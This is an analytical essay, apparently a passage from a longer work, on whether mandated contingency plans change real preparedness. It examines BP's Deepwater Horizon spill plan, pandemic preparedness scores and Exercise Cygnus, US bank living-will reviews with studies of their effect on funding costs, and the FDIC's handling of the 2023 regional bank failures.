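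According to the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP claimed that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. That was about eight times the well's peak flow, which the government later estimated at 62,000 barrels a day. Skimmers collected only about 3% of the roughly 4.9 million barrels spilled. That is about 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than a third of the claimed daily capacity. The planners had counted what the equipment could pump, but a skimmer can collect only the oil it reaches, and oil on open water soon spreads into a thin, broken film.

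BP's rivals had filed much the same plan. Five companies had submitted plans of more than 500 pages with the same comforting language, according to a news report that SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, carried after a congressional hearing. Three listed Lutz, and four planned to protect walruses. MMS had prescribed the headings but had not required any mention of walruses, and it approved all five plans. The copyright line on the first page of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) names an outside firm, The Response Group, so BP's own managers may have learned little from the planning.

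In its January 2011 report, the commission traced the strange wildlife to text that the planners had copied from government websites. It found that the MMS regional office had approved the plan without additional analysis, and recommended that such plans also require approval from the Coast Guard, the EPA and NOAA, the federal ocean agency.

Closer reading would have caught the dead expert listed in the plan, but it would not have stopped the oil. An accurate plan would have shown that most of the oil from a deepwater blowout would escape, and MMS would then have had to decide whether to allow drilling anyway. Because the plan used the 500,000-barrel figure, both sides avoided that decision. This is a single case, and people looked at the plan because the response had failed, so it shows that a regulator can approve an empty plan but not how often that happens.

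### Scoring countries before Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of Covid-19, used public information to score 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. No law requires a country to score well, so the index cannot test the effect of a mandate, but it can test whether experts who examine preparations on paper can tell which countries will cope with an outbreak.

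Early results were poor. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index, and a similar assessment that the World Health Organization organises, with deaths per million up to July 2020. It used the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. The two sets of scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths (0.31 and 0.37), and countries with better scores tended to report slightly more deaths, not fewer.

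One reason is that well-prepared countries count their dead more fully. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%, the first appears to have done three times as badly. A gap this large is realistic, since the background to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) cites an estimate that true deaths worldwide were at least three times the reported number. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined excess deaths, those above the number expected in a normal year, during the first wave. The index's score for detecting disease stood out in the paper's models of the deaths that official Covid-19 counts had missed.

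Age also matters, because rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations, and Covid-19 killed mainly old people. After correcting for age and missing deaths, the 2024 analysis linked a 10% higher score to about 10% fewer deaths. The range of uncertainty reached zero, so the data were also compatible with no benefit.

The result also depends on when researchers stop counting. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and the UK at several points in the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). Vaccines had arrived in between, and high-scoring countries may have been quicker to buy and distribute them. The group had fewer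 than thirty countries, and a high score is partly a sign of wealth, so the later correlation is modest evidence that preparation saved lives. The raw comparisons from 2020 are even weaker evidence that it did not.

### Exercise Cygnus

The UK had also rehearsed its plans. In October 2016 about 950 people, including ministers and emergency staff, spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability could not meet the demands of such a pandemic, and drew up 22 detailed lessons.

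The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) describes "a lack of action" after such exercises. The government set up a board to implement the lessons of Cygnus, then paused much of the work to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. Most of the lessons had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived. Some witnesses argued that the EU preparations had helped in other ways, for example by strengthening medicine supplies.

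Finishing the list would not have been enough. The Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza and focused more on coping with the effects of a spreading virus than on stopping the spread. Officials virtually abandoned it in 2020. A smaller 2016 exercise, Alice, had dealt with MERS, a coronavirus disease, and its participants had asked for options for quarantining people exposed to it.

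The Inquiry recommended regular UK-wide exercises that follow a pandemic through several waves. It also recommended that each government publish its findings and an action plan within three months of any civil emergency exercise. The UK Government had closed neither recommendation by its June 2025 update (UK Government, 2025).

### What carries over to a single firm's rare crisis

The pollution result should apply best to work that benefits a firm in ordinary times. A bank that maps its contracts and computer systems for a living will can use the map right away, much as a factory can benefit from a plan to use less solvent. The result is much weaker evidence about changes that help only if the bank fails.

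Factories also get feedback that banks do not. If a plant's plan was poor, next year's release figures may show it, and the plant can try again while the state compares it with its neighbours. Nothing corrected BP's estimate of how much oil its skimmers could recover until the well blew out. A bank can likewise file one living will after another without learning whether any would have worked.

Exercises can fill some of the gap, and Cygnus did reveal faults before the real event. But no one had both the authority and the motive to get them fixed while other work seemed more urgent. Firms have an advantage here because a board can give the job to a named executive, and a regulator can ask that person about it every quarter.

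Self-reported numbers are a problem in every kind of plan. Massachusetts plants could drop below a threshold, and BP could quote pumping capacity. A bank has similar discretion when it estimates how much cash it would need in a resolution, as does an AI developer that tests its own model against its own threshold. Bui's result for easily monitored substances suggests that penalties work where an outsider can check the figure.

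Near misses are another measure that can stand in for disasters. The National Academies committee advised regulators to work with industry to collect and analyse them, but doubted that they track major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable targets. A plant with few small leaks can still explode. Banks have near misses too, such as a sudden outflow of deposits that stops in time, but a bank that has never had one can still suffer a run.

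## Outside review with power to reject: US living wills since 2012

The regulators who approved BP's spill plan could have sent it back, but they never analysed it. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the Federal Reserve and the FDIC stronger powers and required them to review every Title I plan. If they agree that a plan is inadequate, they can raise the group's capital requirements, restrict its growth and eventually order it to sell businesses. Since the first plans arrived in July 2012, the two agencies have jointly rejected five, all in April 2016, and penalised one group, Wells Fargo.

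### How a rejection works

According to Robertson's *Blowing Hot Air* (2018), the largest groups, with at least $250 billion of assets outside their banks, had to file living wills by July 2012, the next tier a year later and the rest by the end of 2013. The last wave included about 115 firms. The agencies have since cut the number of filers.

Each agency judges a plan separately, and they declare a deficiency only if both find that it is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve must first consult the regulators that supervise the group's subsidiaries. The agencies can force a sale only if both also judge it necessary for an orderly bankruptcy. At the normal pace, that takes at least 39 months from a bad filing: twelve for the review, three for the group to revise its plan and 24 under stricter requirements or limits on growth, plus the time the agencies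 take to judge the revision. No group has come close to a forced sale.

A shortcoming does not trigger that deadline, but if the group has not dealt with it by its next plan, the agencies may declare a deficiency.

### From the 2014 criticisms to Wells Fargo

When the agencies wrote the rule in 2011, they told banks they did not expect to find the first plans deficient. But on 5 August 2014 they criticised the plans of eleven banking groups. Seven were American, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, and four were European.

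The FDIC found the plans "not credible", the phrase in the statute, while the Federal Reserve said only that the groups had to take immediate action to make themselves easier to resolve. Without a joint finding, there was no deficiency or deadline under the statute, so the agencies set their own deadline. They expected to use their legal powers if the next plans, due in July 2015, did not fix the faults.

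They also told the groups to simplify their legal structures, change their financial contracts so that trading partners could not end them as soon as the parent failed, keep shared services such as computer systems running, and show that they could produce reliable information quickly.

In April 2016 the agencies carried out much of their threat, jointly finding the 2015 plans of five groups not credible: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither group faced a formal deficiency. Of the eight largest US groups' plans, only Citigroup's was rejected by neither agency, and it still had shortcomings.

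The five banks had until 1 October to file revisions. Four satisfied the agencies, but Wells Fargo had fixed only its governance deficiency, not the two concerning its legal entities and shared services. In December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities and from buying non-bank subsidiaries. If it failed again, they would cap the size of its non-bank and brokerage businesses. It filed another revision by the end of March 2017, and the agencies lifted the restrictions that April.

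The penalty probably had little effect on Wells Fargo, which did most of its business in the US and was already dealing with a scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' consent. But the bank did go back to work on its structure because outsiders had refused its plan. The penalty came 17 months after the bank filed the plan, and the cure came about four months later.

### Milder letters

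The agencies have declared no deficiency since then. In June 2024 they found shortcomings in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to wind down their derivatives. A large dealer holds huge numbers of these contracts, and if its parent failed, its trading subsidiaries would have to close them out over many months without running out of cash. When the agencies asked the groups to redo the calculation quickly with inputs that differed from their plans, the results were poor. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve did not, so it counted as a shortcoming. All four groups had fixed the problem by May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

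In the same announcement, the agencies reported no shortcoming or deficiency in the latest plans of the eight largest US groups and 56 foreign ones. Most of the foreign groups received identical letters. The *Template Letter to 53 Foreign Banking Organizations* (2026) states in a few sentences that the agencies found nothing wrong and that the recipient's next plan is due in July 2028. These groups file only a reduced plan.

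In September 2026, the agencies sent 15 letters about plans filed the previous October. In one, they raised the doubts about American Express that Sanneh reported as "significant uncertainty". American Express had described a preferred strategy and several alternatives in the public section of its *Resolution Plan* (2025), all meant to work without extraordinary government support or harm to US financial stability.

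Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, voted against the letter as a member of the FDIC's board. According to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026), Gould objected that the agencies had told the company to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it did not. The feedback was less serious than a shortcoming, but the agencies could still take harsher action after the next plan. The changes most likely to protect American Express from that would be costly and, in Gould's view, wrong for the company.

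If American Express now reorganises itself, the review will have changed the company's structure without any formal finding. If it only rewrites a chapter of its plan and the agencies drop the matter, the review will appear to have changed the document but not the company. The next plan is not due for about two years, and its public section may not show which of these happened.

The agencies' findings have become fewer and milder. They criticised all eleven plans in August 2014, jointly rejected five of eight in April 2016, and declared no deficiency in any of the 79 plans they answered in 2026. Better plans or more lenient reviewers could explain this pattern.

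The four groups repaired their derivatives calculations after criticism, but regulators also became more sceptical of the exercise. In May 2026, FDIC Chairman Travis Hill said the agency expected to reconsider parts of the process with the Federal Reserve (*Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*). The law firm Moore & Van Allen noted in *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* that the letters to the eight largest groups left them to decide how to refine their capabilities.

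### What the largest banks changed

The eight largest US banking groups are easier to take apart than they were in 2012. They have fewer legal entities, they hold money where a failing subsidiary would need it, and many of their contracts would survive the parent's bankruptcy. All eight now plan for a single point of entry, in which only the parent fails.

Placing money in advance is the least familiar of these. Suppose a group's London brokerage would need $30 billion to get through the weeks after the parent's bankruptcy, and the group keeps that money in its New York bank. American regulators may refuse to let it leave, and the brokerage would then collapse even though the group has enough money overall. But if the group keeps all $30 billion in London, it cannot use the money for an unexpected shortfall in Tokyo. The agencies therefore asked the groups to estimate each major subsidiary's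 needs, place some of the money in that subsidiary and keep the rest where they could send it anywhere.

The groups also had to estimate how much cash and capital their subsidiaries would need after the parent filed for bankruptcy. That figure affects when the parent must file, because the subsidiaries will also fail if the parent waits until the money is gone.

The contracts problem dates back to Lehman's failure, when its trading partners rushed to end their derivatives. In November 2014, three months after the agencies' criticisms, large banks began signing an industry protocol in which they agreed to wait briefly before ending contracts with one another if one of them failed. The groups also rewrote agreements with suppliers so that a supplier who was still being paid could not end the contract because the parent was bankrupt.

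Other rules were pushing in the same direction at the same time.

| Change | What the reviews demanded | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer and simpler legal entities | The 2014 criticisms called for simpler structures; Wells Fargo's penalty in 2016 rested partly on this | Capital surcharges that rise with a group's size and complexity; the cost of running thousands of companies |
| Cash and capital placed in advance | Estimates for each major subsidiary, set out in letters and guidance | Liquidity rules requiring enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress |
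| Contracts that survive failure | The 2014 criticisms asked for changes to financial contracts | Rules in 2017 that made such terms compulsory in the largest groups' derivatives |
| Losses taken at the parent | A strategy that would work, with no particular one prescribed | A rule, final in December 2016, requiring the parent to issue enough long-term debt to absorb losses |

The evidence that the reviews changed what banks do is strongest for the estimates of cash and capital. In a statement in May 2026, Gould (2026) complained that these costly requirements had first appeared in feedback letters and guidance, without notice or a chance to comment. Gould saw this as an abuse, but the complaint is also good evidence that the reviews bind, because banks took on expensive obligations that no ordinary rule had imposed so that regulators would not mark down their plans. Gould wants to reduce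 the burden and has a reason to stress its cost, but the origin of the requirements is a matter of record.

The requirements have also grown. Gould described a progression from planning, to planning plus proof of capabilities, to an "assurance framework" that the groups use to check that the capabilities work. The letters discuss strategies for a group failing with much less money than its plan calls for.

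The reviews' effect on legal structures is harder to judge. A banking group can save money by closing a few hundred dormant companies whatever regulators think, and can report the closures as progress in its living will. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) mentions that the banks' subsidiary counts fell but does not trace the closures to particular demands from regulators.

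The debt rule and the reviews together led to the shared strategy, and their effects cannot sensibly be separated. Regulators have said that they do not prescribe a strategy, and Davis Polk's *Triennial full filers* notes this point in the guidance for the tier below the largest groups. But a group whose parent must issue a large amount of loss-absorbing debt, and whose subsidiaries must stay funded after the parent fails, has few reasons to choose another.

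Gould also objects that regulators have pushed banks to structure themselves for failure rather than to serve customers. If they have, banks did change, and the dispute is about whether the changes are worth the money.

### Did funding become dearer?

Investors accept a lower return for financing a large bank if they expect the government to rescue it. A living will that makes a rescue less likely should therefore raise the bank's cost of capital, the average return it has to pay shareholders, bondholders and depositors. Cetorelli, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Traina, then at the University of Chicago, tested this on 159 listed US banks from 2009 to 2016. The living-will rule covered 23 of them.

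They calculated each bank's cost of capital as

cost of capital = (E/V × cost of equity) + (B/V × cost of other debt) + (D/V × cost of deposits),

where E, B and D are the book values of equity, other debt and deposits, and V is their sum. The costs of debt and deposits come from the interest that the bank paid. The cost of equity is harder to observe, because shareholders receive no fixed return. Cetorelli and Traina took analysts' profit forecasts and solved for the return at which those future profits were worth the current share price. If a share costs $100 and analysts expect it to earn $10 a year for ever, the implied return is 10%. The real calculation lets profits change from year to year.

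The 23 covered banks were much larger than the rest, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. Cetorelli and Traina instead used a synthetic control. For each covered bank, they built a weighted mixture of uncovered banks that matched its cost of capital, leverage, market value and other features as closely as possible before the rule applied. They then compared the bank with its mixture after it had to file. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they repeated the procedure on uncovered banks as if the rule had applied to them.

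The cost of capital at the covered banks was 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points) higher than in the mixtures, or about 10% of the banks' total funding costs. The gap was statistically significant, grew over time, and tended to be wider at banks that had scored as more dangerous to the financial system in 2011. The cost of equity rose by about 80 basis points, while the cost of deposits did not change measurably. Cetorelli and Traina had expected no change for deposits, because deposit insurance already protects depositors, and treated this result as a check on the method.

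They multiplied each bank's increase by its assets and summed the results to get an implied cut in the subsidy to large banks of about $42 billion a year. The six largest groups account for about nine-tenths of the total, including $14.2 billion for Citigroup (76 basis points on $1,874 billion). The text of the 2018 paper attributes the $14.2 billion to Wells Fargo, but its table lists only $1.2 billion for Wells Fargo.

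Some of the individual estimates fit the explanation badly. The largest increase, 88 basis points, was at Discover Financial, a credit card company with $69 billion of assets that few people would have expected the government to save. American Express, another card company, had an increase of 50. The two card companies may have had something in common that the mixtures of ordinary banks did not reproduce. JPMorgan Chase, more than thirty times Discover's size, had an increase of 27. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, both of which had their plans rejected in 2016, had increases of 3 and 1.

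The paper's averages also give a rough breakdown of the 22 points. Before the rule, the covered banks funded about 11% of their assets with equity, at a cost of about 10%, and the rest with debt and deposits, at about 1%. At that share, an 80-point rise in the cost of equity adds only about 9 points to the total.

Much of the remainder could come from a change in the mix of debt and equity. Cetorelli and Traina found that covered banks cut their leverage by about 1.5% towards the end of the period. If a bank moves 1.5% of its funding from debt costing 1% to equity costing 10%, its average cost rises by about 13 basis points. The inputs come from different years, so it is partly luck that 9 and 13 add up to 22. But the sum suggests that a large part of the increase may reflect banks using more equity, as new capital rules required, rather than investors demanding more for the same risk.

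Another weakness is that the comparison banks were much smaller than the covered banks. Even after weighting, their average market value was about $9 billion, against $41 billion for the covered banks. In the journal version, Cetorelli and Traina (2021) call this difference in size an important challenge. The ten smallest covered banks averaged about $90 billion in assets, and the ten largest uncovered banks averaged about $30 billion.

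The journal version adds a check that does not depend on analysts' forecasts. It compares the yields on about 22,000 new bonds from the covered groups with those on about 116,000 from other US financial firms. The gap between these yields and those on government bonds narrowed for both after regulators announced the living-will rule, but by about 20 basis points less for the covered groups. That supports the main result, though the covered groups also faced most of the other new rules.

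### What share prices did after the 2014 criticisms

Robertson asked more narrowly what investors learned when the agencies criticised eleven plans in August 2014. He used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return predicted from its past behaviour. If a bank's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, the predicted return is 0.6% when the market rises 0.5%. If the shares actually rise 1.6%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is one percentage point.

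Robertson based the predictions on about a year of earlier prices and allowed for the different returns on small and large companies and on cheap and expensive shares. The sample included the eleven criticised groups and five other large institutions whose plans the agencies had not criticised that day, such as Wells Fargo and the insurer AIG. Over 5 and 6 August, shares in the American institutions rose on average 1% more than predicted, a highly statistically significant difference. Shares in the foreign ones fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

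Banks' share prices rose after the announcement, although a threat of penalties should have lowered them. American institutions gained whether or not the agencies had criticised them, so Robertson concluded that investors had learned the regulators' threat was empty. Investors may have inferred this from the difference between what the FDIC and the Federal Reserve said. Foreign groups gained less because they also answered to regulators at home.

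The timing weakens this conclusion. The agencies made their announcement after the market closed on 5 August, so unless the news had leaked, only the second of the two days can show a reaction. A rise could also have occurred because an unworkable living will makes a rescue more likely, which benefits shareholders even if they believe the regulators will keep pressing. Robertson's data cannot separate the two explanations.

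If investors thought in 2014 that the agencies would never reject a plan, they were proved wrong within two years, though expecting light penalties would have been closer to the truth.

### A new legal power had less effect on the largest banks

Ignatowski and Korte, in *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?* (2014), studied a different part of Dodd-Frank, the Orderly Liquidation Authority. Before 2010 the FDIC could take over a failed insured bank but not its parent company or its non-bank businesses. The Authority lets the FDIC take over the whole group if the group's bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, whether or not the group has written a good plan.

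The new power mattered most to groups that did a lot of business outside their insured banks. Ignatowski and Korte compared changes in these groups with changes in groups the power hardly affected. The more affected groups reduced their overall risk and shifted new loans towards safer borrowers, but the largest and most systemically important ones did not. Ignatowski and Korte concluded that the power had not solved the too-big-to-fail problem.

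*Do Bank Resolution Reforms Reduce the Perception of Too-Big-To-Fail?* reached a similar result across 19 jurisdictions. It followed 1,544 listed banks from 2002 to 2021 and treated unusually low risk-adjusted share returns as a sign that shareholders expected government help. After a country adopted resolution reforms, returns on its smaller banks rose by about 4.6 percentage points relative to banks in countries that had not. The reforms made no clear difference to returns on each country's five largest banks.

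This conflicts with Cetorelli and Traina, who found the biggest effects at the most systemically important banks. Both could be right if living wills changed investors' minds about the largest banks and new legal powers did not. A group that has reorganised itself under pressure from regulators is easier to let fail than one that regulators have the legal power to take over. But Cetorelli and Traina may also have measured the effect of other rules that applied to the same banks.

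### What a higher cost of capital can and cannot prove

The timing of the rules makes that second explanation hard to dismiss. Large banks were already going through stress tests when they filed their first plans. Liquidity requirements began to apply in 2015 and capital surcharges for the largest groups in 2016, and in late 2015 the Federal Reserve proposed the rule on loss-absorbing debt. Cetorelli and Traina attribute the growing effect to gradual reinforcement of the living wills, but these rules would also have produced one. The staggered filing dates do little to separate the two explanations, because all three waves fell within 18 months.

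The deposit result also doesn't exclude the other rules as the cause. Insured depositors have no reason to react to a stress test or a capital surcharge either, so the cost of their deposits would have stayed the same whichever rule was responsible. But many deposits at the largest banks are above the insurance limit, and the rates on those might have risen if investors had come to expect losses.

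Cetorelli and Traina argue that 22 points is a minimum. If living wills also made banks less likely to fail, investors would have accepted slightly lower returns, offsetting part of the rise from the lost subsidy. Their argument is reasonable if the rise came from living wills alone. If part of it came from other rules or from banks using more equity, the effect of the plans could be smaller than 22 points.

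If living wills caused the whole increase in funding costs, investors would have come to think it more likely that they would bear the losses when a large bank fails. That was one aim of the plans, and it discourages banks from taking risks at public expense. But investors can expect to bear losses without believing that the plans would work. Creditors lost a great deal in Lehman's chaotic bankruptcy, and those who expect another like it will demand a higher return than those who expect an orderly failure. A useless plan could therefore raise funding costs more than a good one, provided that the government had ruled out rescues.

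None of the eight largest US banking groups has failed since 2012, and the US banks that failed in 2023 were much smaller. Gould wrote in May 2026 that the failure of one of the eight would "almost certainly not" go according to its plan.

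## When the plan does not fit the crisis: the US bank failures of 2023

The banks that failed in 2023 belonged to the tier below the eight largest groups. California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, on Friday 10 March. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank two days later, and California's closed First Republic, a lender to wealthy households, on 1 May. SVB had assets of $209 billion, Signature $110 billion and First Republic $229 billion. The only larger US bank failure was Washington Mutual's in 2008.

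SVB, Signature and First Republic were all below the usual $250 billion threshold for a Title I plan, so the relevant document was the insured depository institution (IDI) plan. First Republic had filed three of these, SVB one and Signature none.

### The 2018 moratorium

The IDI rule dates from 2012 and at first covered insured banks with $50 billion or more in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for Title I plans from $50 billion to $250 billion. That November the FDIC suspended IDI filings while it considered changes to its own rule. It lifted the suspension in January 2021, but only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and later let them file every three years.

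In *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the FDIC Office of Inspector General estimated when each bank would probably have filed without the moratorium. SVB would have filed its first plan in 2019 instead of December 2022. First Republic, whose second plan dated from July 2018, would have filed again in 2019. Signature, which reached $50 billion in 2019, would have filed in 2021. Under the higher threshold, the rule did not apply to Signature until March 2022, and its first plan was due on 30 June 2023, 110 days after it failed.

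The lost years mattered because the FDIC expects banks to improve their plans in response to its comments. FDIC officials told the Inspector General that SVB's plan was immature because, unlike First Republic's, it had not been through several rounds of review, and that this made SVB harder to resolve.

Even without a moratorium, a size threshold applies late to the fastest-growing banks, because the FDIC averages a bank's assets over four quarters and then gives it time to write the plan. SVB had grown very rapidly and passed $100 billion in assets only in 2021, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. A plan from 2019 would have described a much smaller bank, so it would have been of limited use in 2023 unless SVB had kept updating it.

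### A ninety-day timetable and a one-day run

Before 2023 the FDIC had drawn up a typical timetable for the failure of a large regional bank. It expected to keep the bank on a watch list from about 540 to 270 days before failure, while it updated its plans and considered scenarios. It would then monitor the bank more closely until 90 days before failure. The last phase, which the FDIC called the runway, could take up to 90 days. In it, staff would prepare the bridge bank's documents, compare the costs of different resolution methods and set up the receivership.

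The FDIC learned only on 9 March that SVB might fail, which left a runway of one day. On 8 March the bank had announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of some $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day its share price fell 60% and customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they asked to move another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March. The runway was two days for Signature and four for First Republic, though the FDIC had already spent 48 days monitoring First Republic closely.

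The banks failed with unprecedented speed, but SVB had been on the watch list for 323 days and Signature for 345. A senior FDIC official had said at a public meeting in November 2022 that a large regional bank would probably fail by running out of cash, and quickly. The FDIC's planning documents for both banks mentioned that it might have little time to prepare, but its general procedures did not allow for this. During a phase of closer monitoring, staff were supposed to decide who would do what, but neither bank went through that phase.

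### What the FDIC had ready

SVB's plan reached the FDIC 99 days before the bank failed. A first review takes about four months, so staff had not finished the review or sent the bank any comments. FDIC officials later said the plan named no potential buyers for the whole bank or for parts of it. It also did not explain how much cash the bank would need in a crisis, where the cash would come from, or how the bank would communicate with the public.

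The people who had to carry out the resolution had not read even this much. Since 2019 one FDIC division has planned for the failure of banks with $100 billion or more in assets, but much of the staff who carry out resolutions come from an older division that has long closed smaller banks. The planning division had let ten people from the older division read seven of the 21 plans that banks filed in December 2022. Those seven included First Republic's plan but not SVB's. The older division got access to SVB's plan on 9 March, the day before the failure.

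The FDIC also writes its own plan for each large bank. It had not had time to update SVB's to reflect the December filing, and staff in the older division had no access to these plans either. The planning division had drafted new procedures for large banks by August 2022, but staff in the older division were mostly unfamiliar with them and used the procedures for smaller banks instead. The drafts still had 35 gaps that the planning division had marked as high priority. At the end of 2022, that division had 286 staff for 341 authorised positions.

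The regulator's own planning thus showed some signs of paper compliance. Staff had written the procedures, but many of the people who would need them had not read or practised them. In November 2022 the planning division did hold an exercise in which staff discussed three questions about how they would handle a failure of Signature. They concluded that the FDIC would probably have to liquidate the bank, because so many of its deposits were uninsured. Staff then proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank, but the FDIC had not held it by March 2023.

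The FDIC at first treated SVB much as the Signature exercise had suggested. On 10 March it moved the insured deposits into a temporary institution set up to pay them out. It promised uninsured depositors part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. Over the weekend, customers began to leave other banks. The transcript of the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023) records that on Sunday 12 March staff predicted a wave of bank failures if uninsured depositors took losses.

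The FDIC's directors, who had read the papers beforehand, met from 5.03 p.m. to 5.17 p.m. and asked no questions. They voted to recommend the "systemic risk exception", which frees the FDIC from the duty to choose the cheapest way of resolving a failed bank when that would endanger the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary must also agree, and they did. The FDIC then guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature and moved both into bridge banks. No bank could have written that decision into its own plan, because the decision depended on what depositors at other banks were doing.

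### Preparation that helped

The bridge banks opened on Monday 13 March, largely because the FDIC had prepared tools that would work for any failed bank. A committee from two of its divisions had agreed on template documents for founding a bridge bank. The FDIC had also updated the charter documents with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses such banks. It quickly found a chief executive for each bridge bank through an existing executive search programme.

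The FDIC also offered retention packages to thousands of the banks' employees. These mattered because the agency relied on the failed banks' systems and the people who ran them, knowing that its own technology might not handle a bank of this size. It used an outside crisis communications firm as well.

Elsewhere, staff improvised. The FDIC had expected to hire outsiders as directors of the bridge banks, but it had no candidates ready and appointed its own officials. Some of them said afterwards that training would have helped, although an online course for the job had been on the FDIC's intranet since 2018.

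The Financial Stability Board credited the quick launch of the bridge banks to planning and exercises, and wrote that FDIC staff had well-defined roles. The Inspector General found duplicated work, inconsistent messages and repeated requests for the same data, which confused the failed banks' employees. The Inspector General is probably more reliable on this point because its evaluators interviewed staff and read the two divisions' own reviews of the episode. The Board wrote its report in consultation with the authorities that had handled the failures.

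The Board called the plans the banks had filed a helpful starting point for understanding where a bank operated, which parts of it were valuable and what would be hard to keep running. But the FDIC had no time to check whether the information was reliable.

The FDIC accepted all eleven of the Inspector General's recommendations, including joint exercises for the two divisions, and set June 2026 as the last deadline. Hiring has been harder to fix. Chief financial officer Marshall Gentry reported in the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* that the planning division had spent 13% less than its 2025 budget, mostly because of lower salary spending. Gentry attributed such savings across the agency largely to vacancies, staff reductions and a federal hiring freeze.

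### Withdrawals from the bridge banks

The guarantee did not end the runs. *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC *Staff Studies*, 2026) traces individual transactions at the three banks. SVB and Signature each lost 50% of their deposits and First Republic lost 47%, mostly between 9 and 14 March, Banking Dive reported.

Much of that money left after the failures. SVB lost about a quarter of its deposits on 9 March, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, and regulators closed it the next day before another 62% could go. If it had lost half by 14 March, roughly another quarter must have left after the closure, most of it probably from the bridge bank, where the government had guaranteed all deposits. This is approximate because the estimates use slightly different starting points. TRT World reported that on 14 March Tim Mayopoulos,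 the bridge bank's chief executive, publicly asked customers to bring their deposits back.

The FDIC's researchers thought the guarantee may have prevented even larger withdrawals. In a passage quoted in Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*, they suggest that customers also worried about how and when the banks would leave FDIC control. A company choosing where to keep its payroll account wants to know who will own the bank next month, which deposit insurance does not settle. Hill, who prefers a weekend sale, has pointed out that both banks also lost value after they failed.

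Most of the depositors who ran were large business customers. American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023* reports that households with fully insured deposits generally stayed, and that their balances at SVB rose. The FDIC study also put the uninsured share of Signature's deposits at 76%, whereas staff had told the Board on 12 March that it was 90% at the end of 2022. Different dates and definitions may explain the gap, but it matters because the cost of a failure depends heavily on the uninsured share.

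The FDIC sold most of Signature's deposits and some of its loans to Flagstar Bank on 20 March, and all of SVB's deposits and loans to First Citizens on 26 March. It kept about $60 billion of Signature's loans and $90 billion of SVB's securities and other assets to sell later.

### What the failures cost

When it announced the sales, the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion for SVB, $2.5 billion for Signature and $13 billion for First Republic (Carpenter and Contino 2023, *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*). These estimates equalled 9.6%, 2.3% and 5.7% of the banks' assets, respectively.

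Later estimates combine SVB and Signature and count only the losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts these losses at $16.7 billion as of July 2026, or 5.2% of the two banks' combined assets. Gentry reported that the estimate fell by $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2.5 billion in 2025, so it must have been about $20.5 billion at the end of 2023. Other banks pay this cost through a special charge.

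| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDI plan on file | First, filed December 2022 | None; first due June 2023 | Third, filed December 2022 |
| Likely filing without the moratorium | 2019 | 2021 | 2019 |
| Time between the first sign of a run and closure | 1 day | 2 days | 52 days |
| Deposits lost, mostly 9–14 March 2023 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Outcome | Bridge bank, sold after two weeks | Bridge bank, sold after one week | Sold on the day it closed |
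| First estimate of loss, as a share of assets | 9.6% | 2.3% | 5.7% |

The losses are a poor measure of the quality of the planning. SVB had put much of its customers' money into bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and no resolution plan could have recovered that value. A slow or disorderly sale can add to such a loss, but the estimates do not show how much it added in these cases.

### Would better and earlier plans have helped?

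Staff in the older division told the Inspector General that their initial response was slower because they had not seen the planning documents for SVB and Signature in advance and so knew too little about the banks' employees, technology, operations and intended strategy. An official in the planning division said the lack of an up-to-date FDIC plan made it harder to understand how SVB was connected to its parent company.

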